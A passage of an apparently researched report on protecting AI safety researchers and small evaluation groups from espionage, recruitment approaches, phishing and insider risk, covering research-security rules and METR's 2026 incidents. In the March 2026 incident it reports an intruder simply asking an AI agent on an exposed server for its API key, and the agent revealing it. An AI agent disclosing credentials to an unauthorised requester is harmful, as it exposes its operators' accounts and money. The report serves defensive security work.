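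Even a single report can be useful. *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (Tucker, 2026) says the FBI found the sites through people who came forward about interactions they thought suspicious. The FBI believes there are others.

### After a reply or a payment

Many people will notice a problem only after they have answered, and what they should do depends on what the sender obtained.

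| What has happened | First step | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a reply or CV | Stop writing and save the messages | Note what the sender learned, and warn anyone named |
| Entered a password | Change it from another device and end all open sessions | Look for unfamiliar app passwords and forwarding rules, and warn contacts |
| Opened a file or ran code | Disconnect the device and call IT | Leave the device as it is until a specialist has examined it |
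| Gave bank details | Call the bank | Watch the account for strange payments |
| Wrote a report from public sources | Stop, and tell the employer | Keep the drafts and all correspondence |
| Passed on privileged information | Speak to a lawyer and the employer, the same day if possible | Make sure that the information's owner knows |

NI Cyber Security Centre's *Phishing Scams* recommends that people in a small group without an IT team tell a senior manager about strange activity on a work device. Reporting quickly matters most when the loss can still be partly reversed. For example, if an evaluator has revealed an unpublished way past a model's safeguards, the developer may be able to fix the flaw before anyone uses it. Any lawyer the researcher consults should be their own, because the employer's interests may differ and a conversation with the employer's lawyer may not be confidential.

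Money that has already arrived is best left untouched. Returning it is risky because the sender may name a different account for the refund, and the researcher could then be passing on stolen money or lose their own money when the original payment fails. The bank or a lawyer can advise on what to do with it. Meanwhile, the researcher should keep the payment record and describe the payment accurately to the employer and the tax authorities.

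Someone who has already taken money can still report the offer, though reporting doesn't guarantee that they will avoid legal trouble. Some of the people who helped the FBI find the 13 websites had apparently already accepted payments. Dan Wierzbicki, who runs counterintelligence at the FBI's Washington office, told Tucker that they had found it odd to be paid in cryptocurrency or through an unusual online service.

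## How universities protect researchers

At a university, reports of strange offers often go to the research security office. Research security means the rules and practices that protect research from theft, covert direction, and undisclosed foreign or commercial interests. Universities created most of these rules and practices to satisfy the governments that fund them and to manage collaborations with foreign institutions, and few deal with strangers who write directly to researchers.

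### What a research security office does

First, researchers disclose their outside jobs, income, affiliations and research support to the university. Under Stony Brook University's *Disclosure Requirements*, the university looks for conflicts of interest, in which outside money could bias the research, and conflicts of commitment, in which a second job takes up time that the university is paying for.

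The office also reviews foreign contracts and travel. It checks partners against government lists of restricted organisations and reads contracts for terms such as a veto over publication. Penn State asks staff to request a travel review at least three weeks before they leave, according to its *Town hall discusses research security, global collaboration in a shifting world* (2026).

Universities advise researchers on export-control laws, which require a licence before certain technology goes abroad. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the next office can also count as an export. Published research is mostly exempt, so these laws seldom affect AI safety papers. But someone who tests whether a model can help build a chemical weapon may produce unpublished details that need a licence. The University of Glasgow makes individual researchers responsible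 for complying, according to its *Trusted Research* page, so they have good reason to seek advice first.

The remaining protections are training and a named office that answers questions. *Why research security matters more than ever* (Thakkar, 2026) introduced staff to Manchester's Research Security Hub, which puts guidance and access to experts in one place. Andrew Read, Penn State's head of research, told more than 600 people that they did not need to become experts in federal rules, but should ask if they were unsure.

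Suppose a consultancy that claims to be in Singapore offers a postdoctoral researcher $2,000 for a private report on how AI companies test their models. The contract is with the researcher, so the university's contract staff never see it. The work involves no travel, and the first report uses only published papers, so export controls don't apply. Singapore is not a country of concern, and someone invented the firm last month, so it isn't on any restricted list. Only the disclosure form and the named office could catch the offer, and both depend on the researcher mentioning it.

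### The US rules

In January 2021 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, required US agencies to protect the research they fund from foreign interference. The guidance that followed requires large institutions to run a research security programme covering cybersecurity, travel security, research security training and export-control training. Drexel University's *NSPM-33 and CHIPS and Science Act Implementation Status* puts the threshold at more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support over the previous two fiscal years. The rule applies to universities, federally funded research centres and nonprofit research institutions, according to the Computing Research Association's *OSTP Releases Research Security Memo to Research Agencies; Begins Implementation Timeline* (2024). Probably no AI safety nonprofit is large enough to be covered.

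Each funding agency sets its own start date and then gives institutions up to 18 months to certify that they have a research security programme. BakerHostetler's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* projected that deadlines would run from mid-2026 into 2027. The Association of American Universities was still waiting for agencies to introduce the certification requirement when it last updated *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* in February 2026.

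The requirements for individual researchers are further along. Applicants for federal grants list their foreign and domestic research support on a common form. At most of the main agencies, they also certify that they do not belong to a malign foreign talent programme, as defined by the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The act also made research security training compulsory. The Department of Energy began to require it in May 2025, the National Science Foundation in December 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in May 2026 and NASA in August 2026. Applicants generally must have taken it within the previous 12 months.

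These duties depend mainly on who funds the research, not on its subject. They cover a federally funded study of deceptive AI models but mostly don't cover one funded by a private donor. Universities can go further. Boston University's *Research Security Training Annual Update Due* extended a one-hour course to everyone doing sponsored research, regardless of sponsor.

Universities themselves must report foreign gifts and contracts above $250,000 to the Department of Education, and those with National Science Foundation funding must also report support of $50,000 or more from countries of concern. Neither report would include a consultancy's payment to an individual staff member.

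Military funding comes with stricter conditions. The defence authorisation act for 2025 bars Pentagon money for universities that do fundamental research with listed foreign institutions. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding (Peck, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, 2026). The same month, the University of California, Los Angeles, announced a review process to limit the data its researchers share with some countries (Daily Bruin, *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’*, 2026).

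The proposed SAFE Research Act would have stopped every federal agency from funding researchers who collaborate with "hostile foreign entities". The House of Representatives passed it, but Congress left it out of the final defence act for 2026, the Association of American Universities reported. Universities had complained to Congress about the bill's "enormously broad definitions", according to the American Institute of Physics.

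### Britain and Canada

Britain relies more on advice. The National Protective Security Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre publish *Trusted Research*, a set of guides for academics, university leaders and funders on working safely with foreign partners. A separate campaign, Think Before You Link, deals with fake profiles on professional networks. Its advice is voluntary, and it is the official British guidance closest to the approaches that AI safety researchers face. It teaches four Rs: recognise the profile, realise the threat, report it and remove it. The University of Oxford passes these on to its members and warns that some areas of research may interest hostile states.

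The binding duties come from grant terms and legislation. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, has required grant holders to carry out due diligence on their collaborations since 2021, and added two conditions in 2024. UKRI's *Trusted research and innovation* also describes the relevant laws. Export controls apply to everyone. Many foreign students and researchers need a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they work on subjects with military uses. The National Security and Investment Act lets ministers examine deals in 17 sensitive areas, including AI. UKRI applies enhanced checks to research it funds in any of these areas, so AI safety projects with UKRI money can expect them.

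Some critics want tougher rules. ukctransparency's *'One Network, Two Systems'* calls the British system "advisory, fragmented, and focused on individuals rather than institutions". Calling it advisory goes too far, since the approval scheme and the grant conditions are compulsory.

The UK government also runs a 19-person team that advises universities. The team has handled more than 500 cases since March 2022 and lists AI among the six subjects it advises on most, according to the government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). In February 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked about an MI5 warning that hostile states use networking sites and money to form relationships with academics. In reply, a minister promised £3 million for advice and support, along with an Academic Interference Reporting Route (Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education*, 2026).

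Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern has applied since May 2024 to grants from the three federal research councils and the Canada Foundation for Innovation. If a project aims to advance a technology on the government's sensitive list, nobody working on it under the grant may be affiliated with, or receive funding or other support from, any organisation on a separate list of named research organisations. The first version of that separate list had 103 organisations, most in China and the rest in Iran and Russia.

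AI is on the list, but the policy covers only research that advances a listed technology, not research that merely uses one. A new method for training safer models would probably count, but a history of AI regulation would not.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does AI safety work fall under it? |
|---|---|---|
| US research security programmes | Institutions with more than $50 million a year in federal research support | Yes, at those institutions |
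| US disclosure, training and talent-programme rules | Senior researchers on federal grants | If the grant is federal |
| Trusted Research and Think Before You Link | Nobody | The advice fits, but it is voluntary |
| UKRI grant conditions | Organisations with UKRI funding | Yes, with enhanced checks |
| Canada's sensitive research policy | Researchers working under federal grants | If the project advances AI technology |

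All of these rules are much better at catching an open partnership with a military university in China than at catching a front company. Lists of countries and organisations work only when the other party gives its real name and location, and a front company usually gives neither.

### Friendly strangers and fake awards

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the University of California runs for the US government, has warned its staff about polite, AI-written scam emails that had already drawn dozens of employees into correspondence. The senders praised the recipient's work and asked specific questions about it, such as how magnet design affects a particle beam. Some posed as art curators or education consultants. The emails had none of the spelling mistakes common in older scams, and filters had trouble catching them because they looked like ordinary letters from a reader.

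The scammers spend weeks or months gaining the target's trust. They share personal details, ask personal questions and suggest moving to a private messaging app. Eventually they ask the target to download something, log in to a fake page, "invest" or send a payment. Berkeley Lab describes this as fraud, not espionage, and does not say whether anyone lost money, but a spy could begin the same way.

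The laboratory says its scientists regularly hear from strangers with a genuine interest in their work, including students and possible collaborators, and that it doesn't want to disrupt this. But it also tells them not to reply to any unexpected email that praises their research, and to report it instead. Scientists who followed this literally would report many honest students to the security team. The laboratory's other advice is easier to follow because it depends on how the conversation develops. Unlike genuine correspondents, who keep to the science, scammers eventually turn to money, personal matters or another app. That test would work less well against a recruiter for a front company, who may discuss only the research.

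Stanford University's *Award Scams Target Faculty and Researchers* describes scammers who email published academics to say they are eligible for a "Best Researcher" award. The scammers use a form to collect the academics' contact details and CVs, then charge a fee to ship a trophy that is worth little and may never arrive. Stanford recommends researching the organisation independently and asking the department chair or research office for help.

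The fee may be small, but the form shows which academics respond to flattery from an unknown organization. Stanford also reports that attackers have stolen its email addresses and used them to write to people at other universities.

Both warnings name an office to contact, which can spot a campaign when several people report similar emails.

### Does training work?

Most of the evidence on training concerns phishing. The best recent study, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025), analysed eight months of simulated attacks on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a university medical centre. The employees knew that such tests happened, but not when. They received one fake phishing email each month and failed if they clicked the link.

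The medical centre had randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. In four of them, people who clicked went straight to a training page. The page was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. In the fifth group, they saw only an error message.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. Among 1,000 employees, the training would therefore prevent about 17 clicks out of 140. Overall, roughly 13% of the emails led to a click. Which email employees received mattered far more than training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with almost 31% for one about holiday policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

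Staff took a compulsory security course every year. Those who had just finished it were about as likely to click on a phishing link as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

The effect was small partly because only people who clicked saw the training page, so in a typical month about nine in ten received no training. Another reason is that few people read it. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of people completed the training. Those who finished the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but conscientious people are more likely to finish, so the training may not have caused the difference.

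Other studies have found larger benefits. People who take security courses usually do better on quizzes soon afterwards, but the gain fades within months. A study of 7,089 Korean organisations linked more time on training to fewer security incidents. Another, at a company with 19,000 employees, concluded that training helped people spot persuasive phishing emails. Ho and colleagues point out in their review of this work that most of the encouraging results came from laboratories or from workplaces without a randomly chosen untrained group. Without such a group, click rates may appear to improve only because the later emails were less convincing.

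Some studies found worse results than San Diego's. In a 15-month experiment with 14,000 employees of one organisation, people who received training failed phishing tests more often than those who received none. A smaller follow-up found that training helped slightly, but emails that only warned of the consequences of failing worked as well. At a US research university, staff who had completed awareness training were more likely to click on phishing links than those who had not, although the study did not randomly assign staff to training.

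Phishing training probably helps a little, but a university with limited money would do better to introduce passkeys, which protect people even when they don't notice an attack. Training may still be useful if it leads employees to report phishing emails, because one quick report can protect everyone else who received the same email. The San Diego experiment recorded only clicks, but reports at MITRE rose after it told staff about a real recruitment campaign.

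Lessons about links are also little help against a recruiter who never sends one. The Trusted Research exercise *Implementation* is more relevant, as it has academics discuss an email from a researcher abroad who says that they once studied together briefly and suggests a call to catch up. They consider what might be wrong and whom they would tell. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such discussions make people better at handling approaches. UT Austin argues that training should reach laboratories as well as IT staff.

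### Collaboration and scientists of Chinese origin

Many academics think research security is already too burdensome. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has 'chilling effect' on collaboration* (2026) describes a report on British academics' views of the new measures, many of them critical. The report came out of the University of Manchester's UKRI-funded project *Building resilience in international research collaboration*. In the United States, Read estimated that federal research security rules and policies had grown by 172% in a decade. Penn State supports checks on risky partnerships but opposes a White House proposal that, in Read's account, would require federal approval for almost every element of a research project.

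Others reply that the threat is real and that researchers still underestimate it. In April 2024, Chinese officials threatened employees of Sheffield Hallam University and demanded that it stop a research project, according to WiredGov's *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security* (2025). In this case, a foreign government was restricting academic freedom. British MPs have suggested satisfying both sides by funding the present system better. They say it is so slow that cautious universities give up valuable collaborations, and that with more funding it could safely approve more links with China (Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026)).

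The accusation that scientists of Chinese origin have been treated unfairly rests largely on the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. In 2021 MIT Technology Review identified 148 people charged under it and found that 130 were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which also covers ordinary theft of trade secrets.

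The heritage figure does not by itself prove discrimination, because prosecutors were looking for ties to China and people born there are more likely to have them. Measuring bias would require knowing how often other scientists failed to declare similar ties and escaped punishment, and nobody has that figure. When the department ended the programme in February 2022, its head of national security, Matthew Olsen, said a review had found genuine security concerns behind the cases and no evidence of racial bias. But he conceded that the programme had fed a harmful perception of bias.

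Universities' own investigations affected more people than the courts did. From 2018 the NIH asked institutions to investigate staff suspected of breaking its rules on foreign ties. In 2023 the magazine Science reported that 246 scientists had come under suspicion, that 81% of them were Asian and that 103 had lost their jobs. Few faced criminal charges. Many had broken disclosure rules, but before 2018 universities had often treated such lapses as paperwork errors, and some had encouraged work with China.

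Two surveys found widespread fear among researchers of Chinese descent in the US. Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li surveyed 1,949 scientists at US universities in 2021. About 51% of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of other scientists. Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues then surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent, mostly in early 2022. Their paper, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), reports that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more willing to answer, so the true shares could be lower, but the 39-point gap in the first survey is too large to dismiss this way.

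Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on published papers to count scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. Departures rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021, with the steepest rise after 2018. In those years, Chinese universities also offered better laboratories and pay, the US government tightened student visas, and the pandemic disrupted careers and travel. Departures had already been rising for years before the China Initiative, so the count cannot show how many people left because of the initiative.

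Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) addressed some of these problems by comparing US life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the NIH investigations began, the work of those with collaborators in China fell behind, particularly in citations. Both groups lived through the pandemic, so it alone is unlikely to explain the gap, although travel to China was unusually difficult. The tensions therefore probably did some damage to research, including the work of scientists nobody had accused of anything.

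This fear also weakens the defence against recruitment approaches, because every part of the system that could catch a front company relies on researchers reporting offers. A Chinese-born AI safety researcher who expects a report to start an investigation into their own contacts has a good reason to say nothing. Recruiters may well write to Chinese-born researchers more often, hoping that family or old colleagues in China will make them easier to persuade.

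A university can reduce that fear by separating advice from discipline. UC San Diego Health promised its staff that their results in the phishing tests would not affect their jobs. A research security office could make a similar promise to anyone who promptly reports an approach, including someone who has already replied to it.

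## How nonprofit research groups protect themselves

An AI safety nonprofit usually has no research security office, and the person who manages its laptops may also run payroll and book flights. Yet a group of ten to a hundred people that tests unreleased models can hold some of the same secrets as an AI company without employing anyone to watch for spies.

Experienced security staff are expensive. METR, which evaluates models for several of the largest AI companies, had about 30 staff in August 2025, according to its *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025). METR offered between $402,048 and $578,583 a year in an undated job advert, *Chief Information Security Officer*, for someone to lead a new security team and fill gaps that "currently have no owner". Even the lower salary would take a tenth of the budget of a group that spends $4 million a year.

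Such people are also scarce. Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving examined who works on securing AI systems and found a shortage of mid-career security engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers and national security. A nonprofit would be trying to hire the same engineers, though Chaver was writing about research projects rather than how nonprofits defend themselves.

### What METR does

METR has described its own defences in detail, including where they failed, but its practice is not evidence of what other groups do. Apollo Research also tests companies' models, while Redwood Research and FAR.AI do other kinds of technical safety research. The MATS programme trains new researchers, who stay for a few months and often have mentors elsewhere, so a training programme may find it harder than METR to keep track of who knows what.

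METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and puts the level in the names of Slack channels and documents, so nobody has to remember it. Staff can't share a document outside METR unless someone has marked it for sharing. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what it writes.

Several of METR's rules would help against a recruiter who asks friendly questions. For example, METR warns staff that confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information. If an evaluator says "no" when asked about three companies' new models and "no comment" about a fourth, the questioner can guess which company has shared one. Giving the same answer every time avoids this, and METR supplies standard replies to sensitive questions.

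METR also asks staff not to say casually that no AI company is close to a particular capability, since listeners may assume the speaker has seen the companies' unreleased models. Its list of easy mistakes includes putting confidential names in calendar entries, which can appear on the screen outside a meeting room, and betting on public forecasting sites about subjects where staff may have inside knowledge.

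An outside auditor judged that METR's controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. This type of audit assesses the design of controls on one date, not how well they work over time. METR's audit covered only its main evaluation platform and left out the separate environments where developers try things out.

AI companies' terms for giving evaluators access are mostly private. METR mentions "the security requirements of our external partnerships" in its job advert but doesn't list them. A new evaluation group therefore can't easily look up what a company will demand, and may have to negotiate before it has anyone who understands the requirements.

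### Two near-misses in 2026

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. The app should have required a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled it and left the server open to the internet for several days. An intruder asked an agent on the server for its API key, a code that lets software use a company's models, and the agent revealed it. Over three weeks, the intruder used about $600,000 worth of access to public models.

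METR (2026) says it overlooked the thief's use of the stolen key because its own evaluations use models so heavily that the extra traffic did not stand out, and because the developer had given it free credits, so no large bill arrived. The thief had not deceived any staff. The researcher had no access to confidential models, so the key gave the thief none either.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to the most advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried passwords stolen from other sites and attempted to phish staff. There is little other direct evidence in the public record of attackers trying to deceive people at a technical AI safety nonprofit. METR names no suspect and does not describe the phishing messages.

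At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through one of its public websites. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but it also held some confidential results. METR took the site down after the warning, then put it back a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered it.

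METR and its security consultants concluded that nobody had obtained sensitive information in either incident. METR was judging its own case, but its account is more credible because it includes embarrassing details. Despite strong logins and a favourable audit, METR had still needed a tip-off and an honest stranger. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and started monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

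### Government advice for groups with little money

In May 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and nine partner bodies from the United States, Canada, Britain, Estonia, Finland and Japan published guidance for civil society (CISA, 2024). It covers nonprofits, academics and think tanks, so it applies to AI safety groups, although the agencies were mostly concerned with states that spy on and intimidate activists, journalists and dissidents. They say civil society faces a high threat and has little capacity to defend itself.

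The agencies recommend that organisations:

- install software updates promptly and use phishing-resistant logins
- close unused accounts, including those of people who have left
- give staff only the access they need
- choose IT suppliers carefully and check what their contracts promise
- train staff to protect their personal accounts as well as their work ones
- write and practise a plan for incidents, including whom to call

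Nonprofit research groups advise individuals to confirm the identity of new contacts and to be wary of impostors, especially people posing as journalists. They also suggest limiting how much personal information is public. That is hard for researchers, who need a public record to find jobs and collaborators.

Almost all the measures for organisations concern computers and accounts. The list does not include screening job applicants, keeping a record of suspicious contacts or promising not to punish people who report mistakes. A recruiter who pays for reports may never access the group's computers, so a small group needs to add these measures itself.

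The agencies also point to outside help, such as the Digital Security Helpline run by the nonprofit Access Now. The helpline mainly serves activists, journalists and human rights defenders, so an AI safety group should check whether it qualifies before an emergency.

### A priority order for 20 people

A 20-person group with confidential access to models could take the most important measures in the order below, starting with those that prevent the most harm for the least work. The order is a judgement, and the costs are rough guesses.

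| Order | Measure | First step | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passkeys | Require them for email and file storage, and turn off login codes as a fallback | Two days, and up to $2,000 for two hardware keys each |
| 2 | Access by need | List who can open each confidential folder, and remove anyone who doesn't need to | One day, then an hour every three months |
| 3 | Reporting without blame | Promise it in writing, and name the person to tell | One hour |
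| 4 | Shared log of suspicious contacts | Set up a short form that everyone can fill in | One hour, then minutes per entry |
| 5 | Managed devices | Enrol every work laptop in a service that enforces updates and encryption | One week, and perhaps $100 per laptop each year |
| 6 | Checks on applicants | Confirm each new employee's identity before giving them access | Half a day per hire |

Passkeys are the first priority because they don't work on a counterfeit site. The next is to give staff access only to what they need, which limits the damage from almost anything else, including a bribed or careless employee.

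Restricting access and using passkeys work best together. Suppose each person in a group of 20 has a 5% chance per year of losing control of their account, and all 20 can open the confidential test results. The chance that an intruder reaches the results within a year is then 64%. It falls to 14% if only three people can open them, or to 18% if all 20 keep their access but passkeys reduce each person's risk to 1%. With both measures, it is about 3%. The 5% and 1% are invented, and the calculation assumes that attacks on different people succeed or fail independently.

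A reporting channel and an incident log take priority over managed devices because a group can set up both in an afternoon. METR has a Slack channel where staff can raise possible lapses, keeps a log of slips and near-misses, and praises people who handle confidential information carefully. After the March theft, it removed all of the researcher's access and wiped their laptop. These steps were sensible, but colleagues could easily mistake them for punishment. A group should explain in advance that it will do the same for anyone whose account or device is at risk, regardless of who is at fault.

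An entry in the log needs only the date, the name and address the sender used, what they offered, what they asked for, and whether anyone replied. It should leave out guesses about who the sender is. Deleting entries after a year or two limits the harm to honest senders.

One group's log may be too small to reveal a campaign like TA419's, which had fewer than ten known targets. If an attacker emailed ten people chosen at random from a field of 1,100, a 20-person group would have just over a 1% chance of receiving two of the emails. Real attackers often choose several people in the same circle, so the chance is probably higher. Still, groups would notice more if a trusted person at each one compared log entries with the other groups every month.

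Managed devices take longer to set up and mainly protect against malware, lost laptops and missed updates. A group whose staff often run strangers' code should introduce managed devices sooner. Any group can immediately, and at no cost, forbid staff to keep work passwords or keys on personal machines. METR clarified its rules on this after the March theft.

Applicant checks are last only because they don't matter until a group is hiring. A group about to hire should do them first.

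### Applicants with false identities

In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed that it had been the target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. The disclosure about false applicants is direct evidence about an AI company because Anthropic described something that had already happened, whereas companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The disclosure does not establish who the applicants worked for or whether Anthropic hired any of them.

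In July 2024 KnowBe4, a US company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a software engineer who turned out to be North Korean. The applicant used a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph, and passed four video interviews. The background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real person. KnowBe4 noticed the problem when the new employee's laptop began to load malware, and reported that the employee had not accessed any of its data.

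A background check can confirm that a named person exists and has a clean record, but not that the applicant is that person. METR uses both background and reference checks. A small group could also meet a new employee in person and compare their face with an identity document before giving them a laptop. If the employee lives too far away, someone the group trusts could do this instead. The group could also ask former employers whether they recognise a picture of the applicant.

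New staff can also start on work that uses only public models. Someone with a false identity would then have to do the job well for months before seeing anything confidential, though a patient intelligence service might accept that. The same arrangement works for interns, visiting researchers and contractors.

A group should run these checks on everyone it hires for the same kind of job. Checking only people with foreign names would be illegal in many countries, and would have missed the applicant at KnowBe4, who used an American's identity.

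### What AI companies do

AI companies can afford defences that small groups can't. Constantin's article summarises a Financial Times report from 24 November 2026, based partly on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to separate parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where its most advanced AI team works.

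Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Those 33 hires roughly equal METR's entire staff in August 2025.

These efforts have not made the companies safe from governments. Faisal and Mehta both describe a second Financial Times report, from 4 December 2026, about security reviews that used the think tank RAND's five-level scale for how well a company protects its model weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) puts both companies at or just below level 3, which is enough to stop criminals but not skilled state hackers. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3.

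A nonprofit with a few laptops and a part-time consultant should assume that a determined state could break into its systems. Its best protection is to hold less confidential information, by deleting results once a project ends and refusing information it doesn't need for the evaluation. METR's audit report mentions short retention periods among the methods METR has used to protect collaborators' data.

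| Company measure | What a 20-person group can do |
|---|---|
| Former intelligence officers on staff | Name one person as security lead, and agree on a consultant to call in an emergency |
| Divided offices and turnstiles | Keep one lockable, soundproof room for confidential work |
| Permission to enter sensitive areas | Accompany visitors, and keep project names off shared screens |
| Strict vetting of staff | Check identity and references for every hire |
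| Teams that monitor employees | Record who opens confidential files, and leave the rest alone |

A lockable room might have helped at OpenAI, where staff found a recorder on 30 September 2026 in a USB port behind a television in an executive meeting room. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that the trial will begin on 20 January 2027 and that prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage.

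Prosecutors have nevertheless drawn attention to Alfozan's foreign contacts, alleging that a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Even if this is true, an open job offer from another country is neither a crime nor a deception. The defence has argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of stolen trade secrets or of work as an unregistered foreign agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

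According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), a judge agreed on 24 November to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". So far, the case is an accusation of insider risk, with no evidence that anyone deceived an employee.

### Monitoring staff and protecting dissent

Employers worried about insiders often look for unusual downloads, odd working hours, money troubles and dissatisfaction. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on AI companies' search for security staff, mentions advice to go further by looking into employees' finances and social lives and even using lie detectors.

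Someone about to report wrongdoing may show many of the same signs as someone selling secrets. Both may be angry with their managers, copy documents late at night and write to people outside the organisation. Monitoring can show that a person copied a file, but it rarely shows why they did it.

Supporters of monitoring point out that an evaluator is responsible for other people's secrets as well as its own. One dishonest employee could lose the whole group its access to models, and an employee threatened by a foreign government may be too frightened to ask for help. Records of who opened a file can also clear innocent people after a leak.

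Critics answer that spies are so rare that most alarms will be false. If one employee in 1,000 betrayed their employer each year, and a monitoring system flagged 90% of those people and 5% of everyone else, a 20-person group would wrongly suspect about one colleague a year and catch a spy about once in 55 years. In a group that small, everyone would soon know who was under suspicion. These rates are invented, but false alarms would outnumber correct ones even if betrayal were ten times as common.

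Monitoring employees' finances or mood may also discourage reporting, since someone who has answered a fake recruiter is less likely to admit it to the person monitoring them.

Dissenters have their own reasons to distrust security teams. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a guide for people in conflict with AI companies, says that the leader of one such company made a veiled threat against its author. It also says that large law firms turned the author away because an executive had already consulted them. Nobody has independently confirmed the account, and the guide does not name the company. The account shows how threatened a critic can feel, but not how often companies behave this way.

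The guide advises people who know of wrongdoing to give everything to a lawyer, and to share an encrypted copy with some friends and the password with others. A security team would probably treat the friends' copies as a serious leak. A dissenter who has just done this is also a good target for an approach, since a stranger could pose as a sympathetic journalist or offer to pay legal bills. The guide warns about people who show sudden, intense interest.

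One way to address the conflict between security and staff privacy is to monitor confidential files instead of people. A group can record who opens the results for an unreleased model without reading anyone's private messages or asking about their debts. This would miss an employee who passes on secrets from memory, but so would most other monitoring.

A group can also protect itself by giving staff a protected way to dissent. A US law from 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A group can repeat this protection in its contracts and promise not to use its access records to find out who made such a report. European Union rules require employers with 50 or more workers to set up an internal channel for reporting wrongdoing, so for many small groups, setting one up would be voluntary.

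Security staff may object that a spy could pose as a whistleblower. This is a weak objection to letting staff report concerns only to a lawyer or a regulator, because a spy gains nothing by sending secrets there. It is a stronger objection to a general right to take confidential material to the press. But dissenters can fairly reply that much of what worries them about AI is legal, so a regulator may be unable to act and the public may never learn of the problem. A monitoring policy can't settle this disagreement, which is about when the public interest outweighs a promise of secrecy.

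The wrongdoing may be at the company whose model an evaluator is testing. The evaluator could ask, ideally before signing, for a clause that lets its staff warn a regulator about a serious danger despite their duty of confidentiality. A group that badly wants access may be reluctant to press for this.

In a 20-person group, the security lead may also be the director's deputy, and an employee may want to complain about the director. The group should therefore name a board member who isn't on staff to hear concerns in private. That board member should not have access to the monitoring records, and should be able to pay for an hour with an independent lawyer without asking the director.
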